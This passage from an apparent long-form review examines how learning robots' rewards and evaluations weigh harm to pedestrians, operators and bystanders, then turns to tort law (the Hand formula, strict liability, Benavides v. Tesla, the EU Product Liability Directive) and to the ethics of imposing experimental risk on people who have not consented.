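Like Jaeger and colleagues' simulated car, the new method avoided collisions even though its reward penalised them only lightly. But CADRL hit somebody in 3 per cent of crossings and still scored higher than ORCA, which hit nobody, because CADRL arrived a second and a half sooner. A developer who chose between those two by average reward would pick CADRL.

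The simulated people all followed ORCA's rules themselves, so none of them was distracted. In another version, they could not see the robot. The new method still had no collisions, which suggests that it did not depend only on others getting out of the way.

Researchers have since tried other penalties. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022) deducts 20 points for a collision and also penalises the robot for entering places where it predicts people will soon be. The robot earns 2 points for each metre of progress, so ten metres make up for one collision. On a short route, the robot may not have ten metres to go, which makes the collision penalty harder to offset.

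A penalty based only on distance treats a friend in conversation and a stranger in a narrow corridor alike. *SocNavGym* (2023) criticises such penalties for ignoring the social situation and replaces them with a measure learned from people's opinions. In *EmoBipedNav* (2025), a two-legged robot should stay 0.2 metres from a happy pedestrian, 0.35 metres from a neutral one and 0.5 metres from one with negative emotions. A robot that mistakes a nervous smile for happiness would come too close. The robot also receives only one penalty per step, however many people it crowds. This keeps it from becoming too cautious, but it also means that crowding a second or third person adds nothing to the penalty.

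People can also lose time moving aside for a robot. *L2B* (2020) addresses this by giving separate weights to how the robot clears its path and to the crowd's discomfort, so a designer can decide how pushy the robot should be.

*A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) still starts from the same reward values as Chen and colleagues. Its basic reward penalises the robot only for coming within 0.2 metres of a person, but its evaluation measures discomfort at 0.5 metres. Passing someone at 0.3 metres therefore counts as uncomfortable in the evaluation but incurs no penalty in the basic reward.

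Zhou and colleagues combine their measures into an overall score that gives safety a weight of 0.40, success 0.25, comfort 0.15, smoothness of the path 0.12 and efficiency 0.08. The heavy weight on safety is sensible. But smoothness and efficiency together outweigh comfort, so between two equally safe and successful robots, a fast, smooth one that made everyone uncomfortable could score higher than a slower one that bothered nobody.

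### Robots that improve on the job

Some robots now learn while they work, unlike the car fleets described earlier, which mostly drive with fixed software. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 16 two-armed robots to restock groceries, pack shoes, and make tea, juice and cocktails. The robots shared one policy, which was updated throughout four hours of practice. They reached an average score of 95 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a policy trained only to copy human demonstrations.

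The robots received a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. A human operator could take control whenever they thought a robot needed correcting, and the robots learned from those corrections too. A robot that hit a customer with the freezer door while restocking would still earn its reward unless the operator stepped in or marked the attempt as a failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "does not explicitly model execution safety".

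In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes for a factory and make espresso. In some practice runs, an expert watched and took over by remote control to correct mistakes. The robot lost a point for every time step and many more for a failed attempt. For espresso, critical mistakes included spilling the coffee and dropping the metal filter holder. The finished system made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. These results are strong evidence that the robots can do useful work, but they do not show how the robots would behave if a toddler reached for the laundry.

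In *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), a supervisor pressed a key to mark success in most tasks and could stop an attempt early for safety. An attempt stopped early received a final reward of 0, the same as one that ran out of time. Because the researchers also deducted a little for each time step, an attempt stopped because it was dangerous could score slightly better than a cautious one that ran out of time.

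A juice-making robot from that project later served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failure. It used a finished policy and did not learn while it was there. Lei and colleagues also reported success in about 96 per cent of tests in which people aggressively disturbed the robot. These tests measured whether people could stop the robot from doing its job, not whether the robot might hurt them.

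The largest of these projects, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used 96 robots at one site. The robots first learned from human demonstrations and corrections, then continued learning without further corrections. Operators labelled each attempt as a success or failure, reset the workbench and monitored the robots' safety. Their success rate at packing phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent.

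| Project | Who stands by | Why a person steps in | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Operators | The operator judges that the robot needs correcting | An unfinished task |
| Amin and colleagues | An expert with remote control, in some runs | To correct mistakes | Running out of time, spilling coffee |
| Lei and colleagues | A supervisor | To end an attempt, sometimes for safety | Running out of time, an early stop |
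| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Operators | To reset the bench and keep the robots safe | Moving a vase more than 2 cm, poking the table |

None of these examples of failure involves a person. An attempt fails if a vase moves 2.1 centimetres, but bumping an operator's elbow has no separate category. The 96-robot project recorded 30 faults in almost seven working hours. Nineteen began with computers or networks, nine with hardware and two with robots that were not ready. These categories are sensible for keeping a fleet running, but readers cannot tell from them how often the robots touched anyone.

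The omission could also affect what the robots learn. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* copies actions from successful attempts and uses failures to decide which successes to study. If a robot packed a phone correctly after knocking someone's hand away, and the operator marked the attempt as a success, other robots could learn the same movement.

Operators may be the people most at risk. The fleet completed 24 attempts a minute, and each needed a label and a reset, which probably brought someone's hands close to the arms. Operators are participants, but they are also supposed to notice danger, and like test drivers, they may pay less attention as the robots improve.

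Developers have good reason to want fewer human interventions, which take up skilled workers' time. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains software to decide when a robot arm needs help and keeps a human override for safety. It reports the success rate and the share of time a person was in control. That share could fall because the robot had become safer, or only because the software had taken over correcting it.

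Developers already have the means to record more. *Facet-0* (2026) describes robots that install computer parts and learn from the forces they exert, so gently aligning a part scores better than ramming it into place, even when both succeed. A dataset from the robot maker AgiBot marks errors, disturbances, human takeovers and periods of risk, according to 紫牛新闻's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD 2026第三期* (2026). Developers could use the same methods to record contact with people and note whether each person was an operator, a customer or a passer-by.

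### A limit for each contact or an average for everyone

Suppose the delivery robot has an arm and learns two ways of handing over a parcel. In 1,000 handovers, motion A presses every customer's hand with 50 newtons. Motion B touches nobody in 999 handovers and traps one hand with 600 newtons. The average force is 50 newtons for A and 0.6 for B, so a penalty proportional to force would strongly favour B. A limit of 140 newtons on each contact would allow only A.

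Engineers can build such a limit into the motors or their control software, where the learning policy cannot change it, so that it applies to the first customer as well as the thousandth. But like a safety budget, it doesn't encourage the robot to press with 10 newtons rather than 139, and it doesn't stop the robot from bumping the same person all day. A penalty for each contact below the limit, plus a cap on repeated contact, would address both problems.

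Strict limits on distance are less practical. A robot 60 centimetres wide needs a gap of 1 metre to stay 20 centimetres from people on both sides, and 1.6 metres to stay half a metre away. On a busy pavement, it might wait a long time for the wider gap. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Zhou and colleagues count a robot as having failed if it has not reached its goal within 30 seconds.

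A speed limit near people would often be more practical. The robot could stop when someone came very close, move slowly through moderately narrow gaps and travel at normal speed on an empty pavement. It would deliver fewer parcels on crowded streets, and the firm and its customers would bear most of that loss.

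## What tort law counts when a risk falls on others

If the delivery firm sets no speed limit near people and its robot breaks a pedestrian's wrist, she can sue. Tort law makes people pay compensation for wrongful harm. Most accident claims allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. According to Hylton's *Duty in Tort Law*, the injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind.

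Much of the argument in her case would be about breach. To decide whether the firm should have slowed its robot down, a court compares the cost of slowing down with the harm it would have prevented. The court therefore has to decide whose harm to include.

### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand (1947) expressed this comparison algebraically in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

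Hand wrote P for the probability of an accident, L for the size of the loss and B for the burden of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

He put no numbers into the formula. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, and he made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He also counted the attendant's loss of freedom as a burden, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

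The owner's carelessness had damaged its own barge, but Hand reasoned from the danger to other people's boats. If leaving a barge unattended would make its owner liable for damage to others, he argued, it should also reduce what the owner could recover for its own loss.

Suppose slowing down past shop doors would cost the delivery firm 100 a year in lost business. Without that precaution, the robot has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an injury valued at 70,000. The expected harm, P × L, is 70 a year, which is less than 100, so the firm isn't negligent if it keeps its robot at full speed.

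In practice, most American states leave the formula out of their model jury instructions, according to *Misalignments in Tort Law*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, although courts often compare burdens with risks anyway.

### Counting the owner's own losses

Suppose slowing down also prevents 50 a year in expected repairs to the robot, on top of the 70 in injuries to pedestrians. Cooter and Porat (2000), in *Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?*, ask whether a court should count the 50.

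| What the court counts | Burden | Harm prevented | Is it negligent not to slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to pedestrians | 100 | 70 | No |
| Harm to pedestrians and to the robot | 100 | 120 | Yes |
| Harm to pedestrians, with the repair savings taken off the burden | 50 | 70 | Yes |

The last two rows are the same sum arranged differently. Cooter and Porat prefer the last row, which they call the "net burden", because a judge can use it without changing the rest of the formula. Slowing down costs the firm only 50 after the 50 it saves in repairs, and it spares pedestrians 70 in harm.

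Cooter and Porat argue that American courts nearly always leave out the owner's own risk when they decide whether the owner was negligent. The second edition of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defined negligence by the risk of harm "to another". In a 1993 dispute over a ship damaged in its Milwaukee berth, the court discussed the danger to ships and lives but not the damage to the city's berth. A 1999 draft of the *Restatement*'s third edition treated risk to oneself and risk to others as both relevant, which Cooter and Porat welcomed.

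Leaving out the firm's own risk changes the verdict only when slowing down costs between 70 and 120. Below 70, the savings to pedestrians are enough to make the firm negligent, and above 120, the firm isn't negligent even if its own savings are counted. Within that range, the firm escapes liability for skipping a precaution that would save more than it costs. It has no reason to slow down voluntarily either, because in this example it would spend 100 to save itself 50. Cooter and Porat show that when a precaution comes in degrees, as speed does, a court that leaves out the owner's risk will always set the standard somewhat too low.

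The correction would be fairly easy to make for delivery robots. Cooter and Porat expect defendants to understate the danger to themselves if it could count against them, but a firm's repair invoices would limit how much it could understate.

Strangely, though, the correction makes the pedestrian's protection depend on the cost of repairing the robot. If the firm switched to a cheaper robot, so that slowing down prevented only 10 in repairs, the total would fall to 80 and the firm could go back to full speed, even though the pedestrian would face the same danger. Cooter and Porat accept results like this. They say that a bank should take more care than a grocer to protect people from robbers, because the bank also has more money to lose.

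In their seat-belt examples, a driver whose belt is broken should slow down, because speed endangers both him and a parked car. A driver with a working belt should buckle up and drive fast, because the danger to the parked car alone doesn't justify the lost time. By the same reasoning, a firm that avoided repairs by fitting its robot with a cheap steel bumper would no longer owe pedestrians the slower speed. This makes sense as a way to keep total losses down, but it is hard to accept as an account of what a firm owes a stranger, since the price and sturdiness of the robot are none of her concern.

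Exploration can also raise the burden. The *Restatement* weighs a risk against the "utility of the act", and part of the utility of trying a new route is what the robot learns from it. If slowing down would cost the firm 40 in lost learning as well as 100 in lost deliveries, the burden rises to 140 and exceeds even the combined 120. The firm's future gains would then count against a pedestrian who will never share them. A court might reasonably refuse to count the lost learning if the firm could have learned the same things in a simulator.

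### When protecting a pedestrian endangers someone else

Slowing down makes both the robot and the pedestrian safer. Hard braking can help one person and hurt another, as it did when a Waymo vehicle stopped for children and injured its test driver.

Cooter and Porat discuss this kind of conflict using police arrests. An officer can often make himself safer by using force sooner, which puts the suspect in more danger. Any added danger to the officer is then part of the burden of protecting the suspect. (In the case they discuss, *Johnson v. City of Milwaukee*, the court found no such conflict, because waiting for help would have made both men safer.)

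Suppose a man driving his own car can brake hard for a pedestrian. Braking costs him 10 in delay and wear and adds 80 to his own expected injuries, but prevents 70 of expected harm to her. If a court leaves out his injuries, the burden of braking is 10, which is less than 70, so he is negligent if he doesn't brake. If the court includes them, the burden is 90 and he isn't negligent. Counting the actor's own risk lowers the care he owes others when protecting them endangers him, as it does here, but raises it when the same precaution protects him too.

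A robotaxi firm is in a different position because its passenger is a customer. The firm owes a duty to both her and the pedestrian, so a court would count harm to either as harm to others. With these numbers, weighing both harms equally would favour protecting the passenger. The formula has no term for her choice to ride, although a court may consider that choice separately.

If the firm could have avoided the conflict by driving more slowly, the court can instead judge its earlier decision about speed. Vaskov and colleagues similarly compared a vehicle with its default at every point of the run.

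### Rules that do not depend on the cost of precautions

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed that people can recover when a defendant exposes them to a non-reciprocal risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they impose on him. A pilot whose plane falls on a house should pay even if he flew carefully, since the family inside posed no comparable danger to him. Two motorists in ordinary traffic endanger each other about equally, so neither can recover unless the other drove more dangerously than normal. Fletcher rejected the idea that an injured person's claim should depend on what minimizes society's total losses.

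A pedestrian poses almost no danger to the people who run a delivery robot. On Fletcher's view, if the robot injures her wrist, the firm should therefore pay however careful it was, regardless of the cost of slowing down or the price of the robot. If two firms' robots collide while exploring, the risks are roughly equal, and each firm could be left to pay for its own repairs.

Reciprocity is harder to judge on a shared path. A fast cyclist may endanger pedestrians more than the robot does, and it isn't obvious whether to compare her risk with that of one robot or the whole fleet. But the imbalance is clear for people on foot, and it also limits how much Cooter and Porat's correction can help them. Luppi, Parisi and Pi argue that the usual negligence standard fails in "double-edged torts", where people don't know in advance whether they will be the injurer or the victim, but that description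 fits two cars approaching a junction better than a robot approaching a toddler.

American courts make some defendants pay for harm without proof that they were careless, a rule called strict liability. It covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the third *Restatement*, an activity qualifies if it is not common and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Driving is too common to qualify. Delivery robots are still unusual in many towns, but they probably don't endanger people enough. A heavy, fast machine that learned by trying random manoeuvres in a crowd would be more likely to qualify.

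The *Restatement* also denies this kind of strict liability to people who approach a dangerous activity to gain something from it. A visitor who pays to watch the blasting has to prove negligence, but a neighbour whose roof it damages doesn't.

A related defence, assumption of risk, can defeat or reduce the claim of someone who knew of a danger and voluntarily accepted it. The firm could use it against a volunteer who agreed to stand in the robot's way during trials, but ordinarily not against a woman walking to the bus stop, because using a public pavement does not amount to accepting the risk of being hit. Whether the volunteer's agreement defeats his claim is a separate question from whether it was morally sound.

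### Why bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers

Strict liability also applies to defective products. Under the California rule quoted in CALI's *Strict Products Liability*, a manufacturer is liable if it sells a product knowing that nobody will inspect it for defects, and a defect in the product then injures a person. Courts first recognised this liability for unwholesome food and then extended it to products such as grinding wheels and bottles. Most of the people injured in those cases had bought or used the product.

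Peters (1969), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp*, extended the rule to bystanders. Sandra Elmore's new car went out of control, crossed the road and hit another car, and the plaintiffs blamed a defective drive shaft. Peters held that the people in the other car could rely on strict liability just as Elmore could. A later California decision, *Shepard v. Superior Court*, repeats a phrase Peters took from a tort law treatise, which called injury to bystanders "a perfectly foreseeable risk of the maker's enterprise".

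Peters wrote that if the law distinguished between buyers and bystanders at all, it should give bystanders the greater protection, because buyers can inspect a product and choose a reputable maker and dealer, while bystanders usually have no chance to do either. He didn't need that distinction to decide the case, so the decision gives the two groups equal protection.

His point about inspection is weaker for a car that runs on a neural network, because buyers can't inspect the network either, but his point about choice still holds. Buyers can compare safety records, pay for a better system or take the bus, and a maker that neglects their safety may lose sales. Cyclists can't put that pressure on the maker because they aren't buying the car. The market therefore gives makers some reason to protect the people inside the car, but protection for those outside it has to depend more on liability.

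### The Benavides verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* tested this kind of claim against a company that makes driver-assistance software. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Earlier Autopilot cases had involved people inside the Tesla, and this was the first with a third-party victim, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

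McGee had plainly driven badly. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit, and he later agreed that watching the road was his job. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, yet it gave no warning of the obstacles and did not brake. Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot's automatic steering to highways and similar roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often restarted the system by parking and setting off again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

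Judge Beth Bloom let the claims over defective design and inadequate warnings go to trial. She found enough evidence that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries (Stempel, 2025), and held that McGee's own carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

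Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal appears to be undecided.

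Florida's tests for a defective product are not especially well suited to bystanders. One depends on how safely an ordinary consumer would expect the product to perform. Supporting Tesla, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that consumers in 2019 did not expect a car to restrict where they could use Autopilot, watch them through a camera or brake for hazards outside their lane. That may be true of consumers, but the people beside the Tahoe were not consumers of Autopilot, and a buyer may be content with a system she can use anywhere.

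The other test asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. This resembles Hand's comparison and leaves more room to consider harm to outsiders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause needless stops and rear-end collisions. Uber's false alarms had shown that this trade-off is real. The objection is weaker against limiting Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, which would have been somewhat less convenient for drivers but need not have made the car brake more often.

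The bystanders did lose one claim because they were bystanders. Bloom dismissed their negligent misrepresentation claim against Tesla before trial. As the defence law firm WSHB explains, such a claim requires a duty between the parties, and Tesla owed none directly to people who had not relied on its statements. A misleading advertisement can therefore contribute to a stranger's death without giving her family a claim for negligent misrepresentation.

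Autopilot did not explore by trying new manoeuvres as it drove, so the case has little bearing on that kind of learning. It is more relevant to a company that collects data from its fleet. Records of 23 strikeouts make it hard to argue that nobody could foresee an inattentive driver. The delivery firm's logs of near misses could count against it in the same way. This risk might tempt a firm to keep fewer logs, unless the law penalises missing records.

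### The European rules for software that keeps learning

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but does not have to show carelessness.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, courts should consider what the public at large may expect, which favours bystanders more than a test based on buyers' expectations. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for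 the harm that behaviour causes.

Under the 1985 rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence would have been promising if a robot learned a dangerous shortcut in its sixth month on the street. The new directive removes the defence where the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of safety updates within the manufacturer's control. Learning can also amount to a "substantial modification", which the preamble treats as putting a new product on the market, so a delivery firm that bought its robots and substantially retrained them might become liable as their manufacturer.

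The maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, except where a member state has excluded that defence. Under the new rules, the relevant time includes the period when the product remained under the maker's control. A company that receives daily data from its robots will find it harder to use this defence than one that receives no data after the sale.

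The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological injury, but only for natural persons, so companies cannot claim. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for business. If the robot crashes into the newsagent's shop, he can claim for a broken hip but not for the shop window, unless national law gives him another route. The man who jumped out of the robot's way cannot claim for a fright that passes by the evening, because it is not a medically recognised injury.

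The rules may also fail to cover early trials, because they apply only once a company has sold a product or put it into service commercially. A robot that makes paid deliveries while it learns should be covered, but a prototype on a purely experimental run might not be, even though it is likely to be clumsier.

### Whether liability makes owners count outsiders' harm

Economists often defend tort law as a way to make owners count other people's losses. If the delivery firm has to pay the full 70 for the harm it causes pedestrians, it will count that loss along with the 50 for its own repairs. Slowing down would then save it 70 + 50 = 120 at a cost of 100, so it would slow down without anyone telling it to.

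This works best under strict liability. The firm already pays for its own repairs, so a court does not have to account for them, and Cooter and Porat note that the problem they raise usually disappears. Negligence gives a more limited incentive. Once the firm has taken the care a court would require, it pays nothing for the injuries that remain, just as a robot within its safety budget incurs no penalty for another collision. Courts also tend to consider how carefully a robot made a trip, and seldom whether the trip was necessary. A firm that doubled its exploratory trips, taking reasonable care on each, would double the remaining injuries without increasing its liability.

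Even under strict liability, the firm does not expect to pay for every injury. Write q for the probability that an injured person claims and wins, and s for the share of her loss that the firm then pays. The harm weight that liability gives her is

q × s

If 40 per cent of victims win their claims and the firm can afford to pay half of what it owes, the weight is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Slowing down then saves the firm only 0.2 × 70 + 50 = 64, so it continues at full speed. With these figures, it would slow down only if the weight were above 5/7, or about 0.71.

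A small company can pay no more than it owns. If it has assets of 1 million and its robot might cause 5 million of harm, it can lose only 1 million, however much greater the harm is. Bystanders can also lose when one of two defendants cannot pay. Electrek reported that the Benavides jury put the total losses at about $129 million and that Tesla's third was about $43 million. McGee, the driver, had settled separately, and few motorists could cover the remaining $86 million.

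Insurance can fill much of this gap, and a legal requirement to carry it would stop a firm from saving money by holding too few assets to pay damages. But insurance protects pedestrians before an accident only if the premium depends on how the robot behaves. With a flat premium, the firm pays the same whether its robot passes shop doors slowly or fast. An insurer that could read the robot's logs might offer a discount for slowing down. Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, adds that because people dislike risk and insurance costs money, the law should require more care under negligence and award larger damages under strict liability. The case for both is stronger when an uninsured victim tends to suffer several losses at once, as when a crash breaks a cyclist's arm, damages her bicycle and keeps her from paid work.

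Causation is harder to prove when a machine is still learning. Suppose a practised robot would injure nine people a year on some route, and one that is still exploring injures 12. Exploration has caused three of those injuries, so the chance that it caused any one person's injury is 25 per cent. If each person has to prove that exploration more likely than not caused her injury, and nobody can tell from the logs which injuries were extra, all 12 lose. Strict liability for every injury the robot causes would avoid this, because nobody would have to prove what a more practised robot would have done.

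The defendant may also hold the evidence. Electrek reported that the trial judge in the Benavides case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. If a robot updates its policy every night, the policy that injured someone may be gone by morning. The European directive lets courts order disclosure and presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply. It also lets them presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These powers would be more useful if firms had to archive each version of a robot's policy.

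Punitive damages can make up for the cases that never succeed. They bring Tesla's total payment to about 5.7 times its share of the compensation. If only 18 per cent of comparable victims recovered anything, that multiplier would make the average payment equal the full loss. The cap that the three states want would reduce the multiplier to four, which would suit a recovery rate of 25 per cent. The jury did not make this calculation, and the true rate would be hard to find. Many similar cases had ended in dismissal or a settlement, according to Fortune (2025), and Tesla had refused to settle this one for $60 million.

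The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that such awards act as an "innovation tax" and will keep safer technology off the market. The worry is serious when an invention prevents many more injuries than it causes, because its maker compensates the people it hurts but receives nothing from the strangers it saves. But it is a less persuasive reason to leave bystanders uncompensated. If the public gains from letting robots learn in the street, it could share the cost of injuries through a fund instead of leaving it with the people who were hurt.

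Neither insurance nor strict liability does much about small harms. Suppose the delivery firm's robots make 50,000 pedestrians a year wait or step aside for 20 seconds each. Together they lose about 278 hours, but the firm can ignore this because nobody will sue over 20 seconds and most courts would not recognise the loss. A city could deal with the problem more easily than a court, by charging for each trip on a crowded street or limiting the number of robots there at busy times.

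## Consent and fair shares of experimental risk

A court can make the delivery firm pay for a pedestrian's broken wrist, but that does not settle whether the firm was entitled to put her at risk. The engineer who walks beside the robot agreed to the danger, but nobody asked the pedestrian, and the firm could hardly have done so because it doesn't know in advance who will be on the pavement.

### Vetoes and totals

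Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that a rule against endangering bystanders without their agreement would let you stop anyone from driving in your town and let your neighbours stop you from heating your house with coal. Everyone could block everyone else, which he calls "a society of stalemates".

The veto could exempt very small risks. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers such a threshold as one reply to what it calls the "Paralysis Problem". Hansson repeats the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that if stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, a theory of rights has no principled way to say how small a risk must be to stop counting.

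The opposite approach is to add up everyone's benefits and harms and go ahead if the total is favourable. Hansson tests this with a gas leak in a chemical factory. Only one repairman can fix it, and he would have a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion just afterwards. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he doesn't, so by this test he should be sent. Hansson holds that a rational person could still refuse to send him, because that would be unfair and infringe his rights.

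Nine extra expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) has a more persuasive case, in which either one person faces a 90 per cent chance of death or a hundred people each face a 1 per cent chance. Spreading the risk seems quite reasonable here, although it raises the expected deaths from 0.9 to 1.

A total also leaves out who gains. Hansson describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh its health risks. The people next door bear all of those risks and receive only a small share of the benefits.

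### Hansson's fair system

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, then asks when something else overrides it. He works through five rules, each meant to correct the one before.

| Others may put a person at risk only if | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The benefit to anyone is greater than the risk | A few people can suffer for others' gain |
| The benefit to her is greater than the risk | This would stop nearly all traffic, since strangers' driving is no use to her |
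| She benefits, or several people share the same risk in a system that benefits her | People can trade only risks of the same kind |
| The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class could do all the dangerous work and gain very little |
| That system is also equitable | Someone has to say what a fair share is |

The fourth rule allows people to trade different kinds of risk. You might live beside a factory whose product you never use, while someone who does use it lives beside the factory that makes a product you use. The fifth adds fairness by requiring that a person's exposure be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Hansson calls this a preliminary proposal. Under it, the delivery firm must give sufficient reasons for exposing this particular pedestrian to the risk, not just show that the risk is worth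 taking overall.

Whether the firm could do so depends on what its robots replace. If they take vans off her street, she may be safer even though she never orders a parcel. If they replace couriers on foot, she probably gains nothing.

Because the rule judges a system as a whole, a firm can include a needless risk in a beneficial package. Suppose replacing vans with robots lowers a bystander's yearly chance of a serious injury by 10 in a million, and the robots' exploration raises it by 4 in a million. Her risk falls by 6 in a million overall, so the system passes. But if the robots had explored on a closed track, her risk would have fallen by the full 10. Requiring every part of the system to benefit her would catch this, but it would also forbid a stranger's Sunday drive and bring back the stalemate. A more workable test would be whether the firm could provide the same benefits at less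 risk to her.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, treats the Sunday drive differently. He argues that people have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk, because a general ban would restrict their freedom too much. On this view the driver doesn't have to show that his trip benefits anyone else. Steigleder holds that other risks threaten people's well-being enough that whoever imposes them needs sufficient reasons. A company testing manoeuvres on strangers has a much weaker claim to the driver's freedom, since it could often learn the same things elsewhere.

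Philosophers have not settled on one test. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists Hansson's criterion among nine competing principles. Under another, a risk is acceptable to the extent that the resulting harm could be reversed, repaired or compensated, which would favour a robot that might scuff a shoe over one that might break a spine. A third concerns whether the person imposing the risk has arbitrary power over the safe options of those who bear it. Van de Poel recommends seeking a judgement that fits the various moral reasons instead of combining the theories in a formula.

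### Bystanders in medical research

Medical researchers normally need a person's informed consent before they experiment on her. The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which covers research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, for example through an intervention. According to *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024), an intervention can include manipulating the person's surroundings.

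The definition of a research subject depends on who supplies information, which is often not the same as who is in danger. Suppose researchers use federal money to test a robot. If the robot swerves towards a man and records how he reacts, he might count as a subject. If a bus brakes for the robot and passengers fall, they do not count as subjects, even if they are badly hurt, because nobody is studying them.

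The Common Rule doesn't directly apply to most tests of automated vehicles, because the government doesn't fund them, but Goedicke and colleagues use it as a source of widely accepted ethical norms. They argue that these tests meet its definition of research, which is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A firm that kept its results secret might dispute that, but secrecy would hardly improve its moral position.

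The same gap has troubled people who run clinical trials. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018, *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*) encountered it on an expert panel considering trials in which researchers would deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. A volunteer could pass the virus to a pregnant sexual partner, whose baby might then be born with severe brain damage, although neither the partner nor the baby had enrolled in the trial.

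Researchers can considerably reduce this risk by keeping volunteers in a clinic while they are infectious, supplying condoms and asking a known partner for consent. But they can't ask a partner the volunteer hasn't met yet, and that person's position is closer to a pedestrian's.

Shah and colleagues wanted funding agencies to look out for such studies and send them to a special group of reviewers. One trigger for this review would be "substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves", according to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*. This criterion suits a learning robot well, because a healthy adult may be able to step out of its way when a toddler or a man using a walking frame can't.

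There is no agreed standard for how much protection bystanders should get. Eyal (2019), in *Risk to bystanders in clinical trials*, introduced a set of papers on people who may be affected by a study they do not take part in. One of those papers, *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, reviewed guidelines, regulations and scholarship and found that some sources gave bystanders little or no consideration, while others gave them more protection than they gave participants.

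The case for protecting bystanders more than participants is strong where the danger is serious. Participants have been told about the risks, can usually withdraw, and have researchers watching them for signs of harm, while bystanders normally have none of these protections. But a rule that gave bystanders more protection against every inconvenience would make most research impossible.

It helps to separate direct injuries from lost opportunities. *The Ethics of Research That May Disadvantage Others* argues that research is typically permissible when it merely puts non-participants at a disadvantage in competing for scarce goods. A robot that takes the last space in a bike rack seems to do only that, whereas one that knocks over a cyclist causes a direct injury.

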